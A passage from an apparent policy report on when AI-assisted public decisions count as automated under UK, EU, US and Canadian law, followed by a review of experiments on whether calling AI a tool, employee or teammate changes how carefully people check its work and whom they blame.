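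Article 22D also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations stating that a certain kind of case does or does not include meaningful human involvement. The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer with forty seconds and an "approve" button has that opportunity, so a decision approved this way could count as automated in a benefits office but not in an intelligence agency.

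### The duty to inquire

If the officer does read the file, Article 22C does not apply, but the recommendation may still have led her to the wrong answer. Officials make many decisions after reading both a file and a recommendation, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool for immigration cases (covered in a later section). Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in English public law already covers such decisions.

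The duty of inquiry comes from a 1970s dispute about schools. Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education considered the new council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them, and he lost the case.

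Huq would apply the same duty when AI materially influences a decision. The authority would have to investigate both the facts of the case and whether the system was suitable and reliable. In the benefits office, investigating the facts would uncover the employer's letter. Investigating the system would show how often an earnings mismatch is the employer's mistake, which the officer cannot learn from a single file. How far the authority had to investigate would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relied on the system.

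The claimant would face a high threshold. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that the choice of what to investigate belongs mainly to the authority. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational, and showing that a further inquiry would have been sensible isn't enough. In *Balajigari*, the Court of Appeal added that good information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

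Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, questions whether this threshold is adequate for AI. He thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing threshold can adapt. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central, and deciding without it may be irrational.

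Their disagreement would matter most if the agency had incomplete evidence that the system worked. With no evidence, it would probably lose under either approach. But suppose it had a vendor's report showing that 90% of recommendations were correct, and never asked about employers' mistakes. Under the ordinary threshold, a court could easily conclude that a reasonable authority might have made no further inquiries. Under Craig's approach, the court could examine more closely whether the report was good enough. Craig's approach would therefore protect more claimants, but it would require judges to assess technical evidence that they may not understand well.

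Under Huq's proposal, an agency would gain little by calling its system an assistant, because the duty depends on reliance. The proposal also places the burden on the agency, which can test the system. But a claimant has to go to court to enforce the duty, and she first has to know that an AI system was involved. The right to that information is one of the Article 22C safeguards she lacks. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that, outside Article 22, data protection and public-sector rules often require transparency and human review. How much she learns will depend on which of these rules apply to her case.

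### SCHUFA and the European Union's data protection law

The EU's GDPR keeps the older form of the rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that legislation authorises. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would have let an organisation avoid the rule by putting any person at the end of the process.

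The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA could argue that the lender had made the decision, while the lender had not calculated the score and could not explain it. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, and it can be met even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

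This differs from the British test, which is mainly about what the person did. An officer who never opens the employer's letter would probably fail both. But consider an officer who reads the letter, understands it, and follows the recommendation anyway. She has arguably been meaningfully involved, so a British claimant might not get the safeguards. A claimant in the EU would have a better argument, because the recommendation was still decisive. (British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit.)

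Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible to show from the outside that a human actually made a decision. They also note that it remains unclear how much human involvement is required.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggests a practical solution to this problem. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation would treat the system as if it operated by itself. One example is HART, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, although that alone does not show that they deferred to it. The presumption is meant as guidance for organisations,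 and the Supervisor expressly says that it is not interpreting the law.

Misapplying Article 22 can lead to large fines. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for giving people too little information about profiling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022 with no human review, and that Uber has appealed. A company with no reviewers is an easy case, so the fine offers little guidance on an agency whose reviewers approve nearly everything.

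The rule may also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals would amend the GDPR along with other laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiations on the wider package are expected to last well into 2027.

### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives descriptions a more direct legal effect. Its main duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III to the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including the assessment of people's eligibility for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

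- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

The provider, usually the vendor, makes this judgement before putting the system on the market, and no authority has to approve it first. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that writes "collects earnings records for the officer" therefore has a plausible claim to the exemption, and a much stronger one than a vendor that writes "recommends whether to suspend payment", even though the two products could share most of their code.

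The Act does limit this freedom. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that predicted which claimants were likely to commit fraud would be high-risk whatever its vendor called it. The position is less clear for software that compares two earnings figures, which might not count as AI if it were simple enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption overlooks automation bias. Officials can rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them. Article 14 of the Act addresses this danger only in high-risk systems, so a vendor that successfully describes its product as mere support avoids the rule. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that a provider should have to check its system against Article 14's safeguard on automation bias before claiming the exemption.

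That safeguard is fairly modest, since it only requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply display a warning. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a provider that never tests its warning cannot know whether it works.

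The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls workload and training, which also affect automation bias. Yet Article 26, which sets out the agency's duties, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read into it a duty matching the vendor's, to the extent that the agency controls the causes of the bias. Without that reading, a vendor could comply by warning officers about automation bias while the agency still gave them too little time to review each file carefully.

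They also warn that, because automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, vendors may encourage overseers to distrust sound recommendations. Losing a payment because an overseer wrongly overrode a recommendation harms a claimant as much as losing it because the recommendation was wrong.

Exemption can also make poor review harder to discover. The Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. If an exempt system kept no such records, it might be impossible to show later that the officer had spent only forty seconds on the file.

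Article 14 and the other high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products.

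The amendment also affected the exemption in Article 6(3). The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but simplified what providers must enter, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must still document their reasons for claiming the exemption before placing a system on the market. Registration lets outsiders see which vendors have claimed the exemption, though a simplified entry may not tell them enough to judge the claim. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has since issued draft guidelines on classifying systems.

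Even after 2027, an agency that meets the AI Act's oversight duties may still not comply with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that even if an officer is competent, trained and fully aware of automation bias, the system's recommendation could still be decisive in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment.

### The "principal basis" test in the United States

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under it, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system must assess its impact, train staff adequately, and let affected people appeal, though the agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

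The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has concluded that several of its tools fall outside the definition, even though the memorandum presumes that uses of their kind are high-impact. Its stated reason is that it does not fully rely on the tools' outputs when it makes decisions or takes action, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, regards this as a loophole.

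One of the disputed tools is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which monitors the border for people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents when it has probably detected a person. The department says the AI "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise comes into view. On this view the tower is rather like a burglar alarm, which shows guards where to look and leaves them to decide what to do. Froude replies that agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers. The software also filters out whatever it classifies as unimportant, so agents cannot review it.

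The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. An alert is very likely a principal basis for sending agents to a place, but it is a weaker basis for arresting someone there, because by then the agents have seen the person and can ask questions. The department can therefore make the system look less important by describing the arrest as the decision that matters. Froude argues that dispatching agents matters too, because even an encounter with them can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety. If Froude is right, the tower meets the memorandum's definition however carefully agents behave once they arrive.

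The department's general reason is less convincing than its reason for the tower. An output can be *a* principal basis for a decision even if staff do not rely on it fully, because a decision can have more than one principal basis. But Froude's general argument, that anyone who has read an AI system's output will necessarily act under its influence, goes too far the other way. If any influence were enough, nearly every system whose output an official reads would be high-impact, and the word "principal" would be redundant.

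### Tests of role and tests of influence

Canada's federal government has removed much of the incentive to argue that a system only assists. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A department must complete an impact assessment before it uses such a system. The assessment places the system on one of four levels, based on factors such as how serious and reversible the effects of its decisions would be, and the duties increase with the level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive can therefore require human review, which in the other countries is often the reason a rule does not apply.

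The differences are easier to see if we imagine the benefits officer's agency using the same system to recommend suspensions under each rule.

| Rule | What the test depends on | Officer studies the file and decides for herself | Officer signs after forty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Does not apply | Probably applies |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the output was decisive | Probably does not apply | Probably applies |
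| EU AI Act, Article 6(3), from December 2027 | The system's intended task and the risk it poses | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis | Arguable | Probably high-impact |
| Canadian directive | Whether the system assists or replaces judgement | Applies | Applies |

The Canadian test depends on the system's role, and so, for the most part, does Article 6(3). An agency can apply a role test before it starts using the system and plan training and staffing around the result. But at that stage the role is only a description of intended use. This does little harm in Canada, where the same directive covers systems that assist decision-makers and systems that replace them. It matters much more under Article 6(3), where a system that prepares a decision can be exempt and the vendor, who would save money from an exemption, makes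 the first assessment.

The SCHUFA and "principal basis" tests depend on influence, and the British test comes close to them in practice. These follow what officers actually do, but someone has to measure it. Agreement rates won't be enough, so a regulator would also want to know how long she spent on each file, how often she overrode the system and, ideally, what she thought before she saw the recommendation. (A later section covers experiments that collect evidence of this kind.)

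A system's influence can also change while the software and its description stay the same. An officer who studies every file in January may be signing each one after forty seconds in June because her caseload has doubled. Detecting this change would require repeating the test, and an agency has little reason to do that voluntarily if it would probably lead to more duties.

A sensible law could use both kinds of test. Under a role test like Canada's, it could require notice and record-keeping for any system that assists with significant decisions. Heavier duties could apply only to systems that turn out to have a strong influence, and the records would provide some of the evidence for that second test. The claimant would also learn that a system had recommended suspending her payment, even if nobody could yet prove how much the recommendation had mattered.

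## Experiments that change only the label

Calling a system an "assistant" has no legal force by itself, but the word could affect how carefully the benefits officer reads a file before she signs it. Researchers can test this by giving people identical output and changing only the description of its source. If one group misses more errors than another, the description is the likely cause.

Few experiments change only the label, and only some of those measure how well people check the system's work. In others, readers say whom they hold responsible, or whether the system seems to have a mind. The participants were company managers, students and other volunteers. None of the experiments in this section recruited serving public officials.

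### Documents from a tool, an AI employee or a person

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the officer's situation. In the paper, an "AI employee" is often the same software as an AI tool, but the organisation has given it a fixed role, with its own tasks and some authority to act. One imagined AI employee, called Heath Ledger, handles a finance department's invoices. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and recommends approving, rejecting or holding the payment, but a manager has to sign before any money leaves. With benefit claims in place of invoices, this would be very like the officer's system.

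In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues gave human resources and finance managers from private companies 20 minutes to look for planted errors in up to five documents. The human resources managers checked job descriptions, and the finance managers checked budget reports. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. A second group read that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third group read the same about Alex, a human employee. The analysis included the 813 managers who passed an attention check, with between 261 and 278 in each group.

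They scored each manager's review with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that she flags. Suppose the documents contain 30 errors, and she flags 15 passages, of which 10 are real errors. Her precision is 10/15, or 0.67, her recall is 10/30, or 0.33, and her F1 is 0.44. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall, but her low precision would lower her F1.

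Managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. Nearly all of them did when asking carried no penalty, so Wiles and colleagues added a version in which managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Each manager then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among herself, her team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

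On average, the AI employee label made almost no difference compared with the tool label. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the review score runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3 (on a scale of 0 to 100), so a large average effect is unlikely. Managers had generally noticed the label. At firms with no AI agents on their charts, nearly nine in ten of those who read about ALEX-3 later identified the author correctly, and the label didn't make their reviews worse.

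### Firms that list AI agents on their charts

About a week before the experiment, Wiles and colleagues had asked managers whether their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts, and 23% said yes. The label seemed to affect the managers who said yes much more than the others. The table gives the average under the tool label, then the change when managers read that the same documents came from ALEX-3, both in points out of 100.

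| Outcome | All managers | Firms without AI agents on the chart | Firms with AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 48, −0.3 | 49, +1.5 | 44, −6.9 |
| Requests for further review, with stakes | 46, +2.2 | 45, −3.1 | 50, +22.1 |
| Accountability the manager took herself | 59, −1.5 | 62, +0.5 | 51, −9.3 |
| Accountability she gave the AI system | 14, +3.1 | 12, +1.7 | 19, +8.4 |

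In the example with 30 errors, a manager's score drops from 0.44 to 0.37 if they find 8 errors instead of 10 and raise the same five false alarms. The fall of 7 points is like missing two more errors in thirty, which would matter if each error affected someone's rent.

This result depends on a small number of managers. Wiles and colleagues do not report how many managers at firms that list AI agents read each label, but their averages allow an estimate. Under the tool label, managers gave the AI system 13.7 points of accountability overall, about 19 at firms that list AI agents and 12.1 at the others. These averages imply that about 23% of the tool group, or roughly 60 people, worked at firms that list agents. The review score depends on even fewer, probably a little over 50, because some managers never submitted their documents.

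With groups that small, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true fall of 7 points, judging by how much managers' scores varied. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The label's effect on the review score was 8.4 points worse at firms that list agents than at firms that don't, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 point to 16. The evidence is stronger for requests for review (a difference of 25 points, with an interval from about 8 to 42) and weaker for accountability, where the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

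It also matters whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance, because researchers who try several ways of dividing a sample will sometimes find a striking difference by chance. The experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the labels and the main outcomes. The public part doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the comparison was planned.

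Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and report that none of these divisions reproduced the whole pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. But the results by company size fit poorly with their explanation. The AI employee label moved 5.5 points of accountability to the AI system at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, but less than one point at larger firms. One would expect the opposite, because larger firms are more likely to list AI agents.

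The label was assigned at random, but whether a manager's firm listed AI agents on its chart was not. Managers at firms that list AI agents were more junior on average and used AI more often. Some may have worked with agents that performed well, which would give them a sensible reason to check ALEX-3 less closely. These managers were also more likely to say that their firm presented AI as a tool, as a teammate and as a way to advance careers, and even that it discouraged the use of AI. Perhaps some of them tend to answer yes to survey questions regardless of what is asked.

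The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A careful manager might well check a new tool more closely than an established colleague. But this probably doesn't explain the result, because the human Alex had also been there for six months, and at firms that list AI agents, managers reviewed Alex's drafts slightly better than the tool's, if anything.

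This evidence is strong enough to justify repeating the experiment at firms that list AI agents, but not to justify telling an agency that its officers will miss more errors if the agency calls a system an employee.

Much of the publicity went further than the evidence. BCG, the consultancy where most of the research team work, stated in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but did not mention organisation charts. Fortune (2026) and a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who ran the experiment, also presented the result as if it applied to everyone. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, more accurately explains that the overall differences were not statistically significant and that the effects appeared among managers whose organisations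 already had AI employees.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues call the gap between who people see as responsible and who can be held responsible an "accountability wedge". One manager they interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but that when it made a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Another manager, whom Krass quotes, worked with an agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people there would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

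The accountability points roughly measure this gap. When Alex was human, managers gave their team about 12 points more than under the tool label. Those points went to people, who can explain themselves and face consequences. Managers also gave points to ALEX-3, which can do neither. Schmitz and Bryson call this unnoticed gap in responsibility an ethics sink, although the evidence for it here comes from that small group of managers.

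Managers at firms that list AI agents gave the system 19 points even when they read that it was a tool, so the word "employee" did not account for the whole gap. An agency that avoided words like "colleague" could still have officers who thought that part of each decision belonged to the software.

The wedge also doesn't explain why managers would check less carefully. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a tool's output feels to managers like their own work, which they check before signing, while an employee's draft feels like someone else's. If so, managers should also have checked the human Alex's drafts less carefully, but they didn't. Wiles and colleagues answer that managers put AI employees in a new category, neither tool nor person. That fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

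Wiles and colleagues treat the extra requests for review as a warning sign, because managers may use them in place of their own effort. The requests can also be read more favourably, since most managers caught fewer than half the errors and asking for help was therefore usually the right choice under the ticket rule. At firms that list AI agents, managers who read about ALEX-3 made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who read about the tool. These managers may have known that they had checked badly. In a benefits office, a second reader could find the employer's letter that the officer left unopened, as long as she did not assume the officer had read it.

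Replacing a human colleague with a machine is a different change from renaming a system, and it may have the opposite effect on responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people took more responsibility when they worked beside an AI than beside another person.

### The "teammate" label and effort

If the officer thinks of the system as a teammate, she might leave some of the work to it. People often try less hard in a group than they would alone because they expect others to make up the difference, which psychologists call social loafing.

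Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes two experiments, each with 400 people. In one, participants screened venture capital proposals with an AI system that the instructions described as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. The experiment also examined whether any loafing arose because people saw the teammate as more of an agent, and whether the loafing depended on how subjective the task was. In the other, participants moderated online content with an AI system given one of the same two labels, and had either low or high accountability for their decisions.

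According to Nosratabadi, the teammate label induced loafing in the investment task and again in the content moderation task. The published description gives no effect sizes and does not report whether high accountability reduced the loafing. An agency needs to know both. If the label led the officer to do only 2% less checking, her caseload would matter far more than the label. If accountability removed the effect, the agency could use any label and concentrate on making sure that someone asked officers for their reasons.

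The design suits the question about accountability, but the experiment may be too small to answer it. With 400 people in four groups of about 100, it has a good chance of detecting a label effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. For it to have the same chance of detecting that accountability changes the label's effect, the change would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations. A result of "no difference" would therefore not settle whether accountability changes the label's effect.

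*Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams* (Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect. Participants could make an extra effort to compensate for artificial teammates, and they made about a third less of this effort when the teammates had human-like cues than when a label openly identified them as artificial. The difference appeared under both of the experiment's payment schemes. Getu and colleagues think people got less personal satisfaction from helping when a teammate seemed human.

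This supports plain labelling, but every agent in the experiment was a teammate, so it doesn't compare "tool" with "teammate". Compensating for a weak teammate is also different from looking for its mistakes. *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, in the Journal of Management Studies, also reports that simple human-like features are not enough to affect people's motivation to contribute. Motivation depended on whether the AI teammate felt socially present, especially when people were familiar with AI and understood it. So giving the officer's software a first name might do very little until she had worked with it for a while.

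### Sentences that make the system the actor

An agency can describe a system as the one acting without giving it a label such as "assistant" or "partner". It does this when it writes "The system suspended your payment" instead of "We suspended your payment after an automated check".

Earlier research suggests that wording can affect blame even when the facts stay the same. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a restaurant fire. Readers blamed a customer more, and wanted her to pay more, when the text said that she "toppled the candle" than when it said that "the candle toppled". Another research team later replicated the result.

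Petersen and Almor applied the idea to AI. They gave students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed Dr. A.I., and the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

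The 122 students whose answers Petersen and Almor analysed gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 50 when the story made it the actor and 49 when it did not. Petersen and Almor argue that these averages hide a difference, since many students chose the ends or the exact middle of the scale. Results from a statistical model that allows for this suggest that making the AI the actor led students with little experience of AI to hold it more responsible, but not those with more experience. The researchers think inexperienced readers are more inclined to imagine a humanlike agent behind the sentence.

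They also conclude that students held the company less responsible when the AI was the actor, whatever their experience. This would be the more worrying finding for government, because an agency could deflect complaints just by changing its grammar. But the finding depends heavily on the statistical model, and the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher when the AI was the actor (72 against 69).

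The study is therefore weak evidence that grammar shifts blame from an organisation to its software. Most of the students were in their first two years at university, and half rated their experience with AI at 10 or below out of 100, so even the "experienced" students had little experience. They were also judging someone else's accident, so the result may be relevant to how a claimant would read a letter from the benefits agency, but not to how carefully the officer would read the file.

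### When people believe a label

A label can only affect people who take it seriously, and sometimes they don't. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked German-speaking volunteers to imagine a working day in recruitment or science with the help of an AI system. The scenario presented the AI as a tool to some volunteers and as a teammate to others. They then rated the AI from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). Both groups thought of it as a tool, with an average rating of 28 after the tool scenario and 31 after the teammate scenario, a difference that could easily be chance.

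Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the two scenarios may have been too alike, that reading about a colleague differs from working with one, and that people arrived with firm opinions about what AI is. The sample was also small, with 81 people in one group and 65 in the other, so the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. People who regarded the AI as a teammate reported a much stronger feeling of team cohesion. This does not show that a teammate label creates cohesion, because the label had not produced that belief. The questionnaires on teammate perception and cohesion also measured nearly the same thing.

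Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, found an effect on a different measure, mind perception, which is the extent to which people attribute mental capacities to something. It has two parts: agency, such as the ability to plan and pursue goals, and conscious experience, such as the ability to feel. In an experiment with 505 American students, those who read that a new AI system was joining their team as a "teammate" attributed more of both to it than those who read that it was a "tool".

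The difference was much smaller between "teammate" and "support", a word fairly close to "assistant". The average rating for agency was 4.68 out of 7 for an AI labelled "teammate" and 4.35 for one labelled "support", a difference just short of statistical significance. Ratings for conscious experience did not differ reliably. The same labels had no detectable effect on how students saw a human newcomer. People already know that a human colleague can plan and feel, so the label doesn't change their view, but they are less sure about a machine.

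Calling the system a "teammate" rather than a "tool" seemed to have two opposing effects on whether students welcomed it. The word "teammate" led students to see more agency in the system, and students who saw more agency found it more useful. This raised its perceived usefulness by about 0.10 points on the seven-point scale. But among students who saw equal amounts of mind in the system, "teammate" lowered perceived usefulness by 0.27 points, perhaps because the word irritated them or made them worry about their jobs. The exact size of each effect is uncertain, because Harris-Watson and colleagues randomly assigned the label but not how much mind people saw. Still, the result shows how an average effect near zero could hide real reactions in both directions.

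Harris-Watson and colleagues did not measure checking, so it is unclear how seeing more of a mind in the system would affect the benefits officer's checking. She might trust the system's judgement and read less of the file, or she might equally suspect that something with goals of its own needs watching. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) varied whether an AI was described as autonomous or sentient, and found that sentience changed people's reactions more on average. Agencies often advertise their software as autonomous but have little reason to claim that it has feelings.

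Wiles and colleagues use the term "institutional credibility" to explain when a label works. Staff may dismiss it as talk when software is called an employee, but they take the label more seriously once the organisation formally gives the system a place on the organisation chart, a job description and a manager. On this account, the ALEX-3 label failed at most firms because managers there had never seen an organisation treat AI as staff.

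The account is plausible, and it would explain why a few lines about an imaginary teammate had so little effect in Hoffmann and colleagues' study. But the main evidence for it is the comparison between firms that list AI agents on their charts and firms that don't, which has the problems described above. Managers at firms that list agents may respond to the label because the chart makes it credible, or because they have used AI agents and learned to rely on them. A company could separate these explanations by introducing the same agent in every department and choosing at random which departments put it on the chart.

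### Applying the results to public offices

Wiles and colleagues deliberately excluded the public sector, so an agency has to decide for itself how far their results apply. Agencies differ from companies partly because law fixes many public duties. A company can decide that a manager is no longer responsible for invoices, but a benefits agency usually cannot reassign decisions on claims just by changing its organization chart, because legislation determines who may make them.

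This could make the label less believable. An officer who knows that the law requires a person to decide may regard "digital employee" as a slogan, in which case the null average result is the better guide. But staff may also find a label unusually credible when it comes from their own government employer. Nobody has measured whether civil servants in Futian believed the "employee" label or the official assurance that the AI only assisted them.

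If officers did believe the label, fixed legal duties would not protect them from the accountability wedge and might make it worse. An officer who felt that a suspension was partly the system's doing would still be answerable for all of her part in it, and she might learn this only when a claimant appealed.

Real consequences could also weaken the label's effect. The managers in the experiment risked a few tickets over documents that were not their own, while the officer may have to justify her decision to an auditor or a tribunal. Wiles and colleagues cite research showing that people check information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. They recommend that organisations name a human owner for each AI agent and set minimum standards for review, though their experiment tested neither measure.

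The task also differed, because managers were proofreading drafts. That is most like an officer checking a letter that a system has written to a claimant. To catch the wrong suspension, however, the officer would have to open another document and compare it with the recommendation. A label that made her read less closely might also make her less likely to open that document, but an experiment on proofreading cannot establish that.

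An agency could test this on its own staff without putting any claimant at risk. It could give officers old or invented files with planted errors, show them all the same recommendations, and randomly assign each officer to see the system called a "tool" or a "digital colleague". Some files should have no recommendation, to measure how officers perform unaided, a baseline most agencies lack. If officers' scores varied about as much as the managers' did, roughly 140 officers for each label would give the agency an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point fall in F1.

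## Experiments on who is blamed for a bad decision

When the claimant learns that her payment stopped by mistake, she may blame the officer, the agency, the vendor or the software. Her choice could affect how the people involved behave. An officer who expects blame for overriding the software has a reason to follow it, and the agency has less reason to test the software if it expects people to blame the software for mistakes.

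Researchers usually describe a bad decision to members of the public and ask whom they blame. Most of the experiments vary whether a machine was involved, but few vary what the machine is called, so they are mainly evidence about machine advice in general.

### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

Some legal scholars expect judges to have the same incentive as the benefits officer to follow an algorithm's advice, because following it would reduce the blame for a mistake and rejecting it would increase the blame.

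Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In one of the seven versions, the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected. Respondents rated how much they blamed each actor.

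The first study pooled two representative American samples, with 2,765 people in all. Respondents blamed a judge who had received advice slightly more than one who decided alone, whether or not the judge followed the advice. Following the algorithm's advice raised blame by about 9% of the length of the scale, and rejecting it raised blame by about 6%. The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across the kinds of advice. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both made no significant difference, and respondents were no less likely to vote for a judge who had used advice.

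The second study gave 1,423 new respondents one of three versions: the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or rejected it. The judge was again blamed slightly more when the judge received advice, but this time the increase was not statistically significant. The increase in the first study may therefore be too small to matter. The researchers had predicted that following an algorithm would reduce blame, but neither study found a reduction.

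Respondents may have reacted in opposite ways, which the averages would not show. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for ignoring one.

Ozer and colleagues also found some evidence that people blame judges for giving up their own judgement. In a statistical model from the second study, the belief that the judge should have relied less on the algorithm accounted for about 66% of the effect of following it. The effect itself may be zero, and the researchers advise caution about this result. But respondents often made the same point in their comments, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office". If this is right, the benefits officer would gain little public sympathy by explaining that she followed the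 recommendation on the screen.

Her situation differs from the judge's in one important way. The judge's mistake was always too lenient, so respondents never considered an official who had harmed someone by following a harsh recommendation. They were also members of the public, and the officer may worry more about her own manager, who influences her promotion and may have chosen the system. (Judges sometimes act as if advice protects them, as a later section on court records explains.)

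### Public bodies that use algorithms

A claimant who never learns which officer signed the suspension may blame the agency as a whole. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on blame for public organisations with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held an organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. They held it more responsible when it had developed the algorithm in-house than when an outside developer had.

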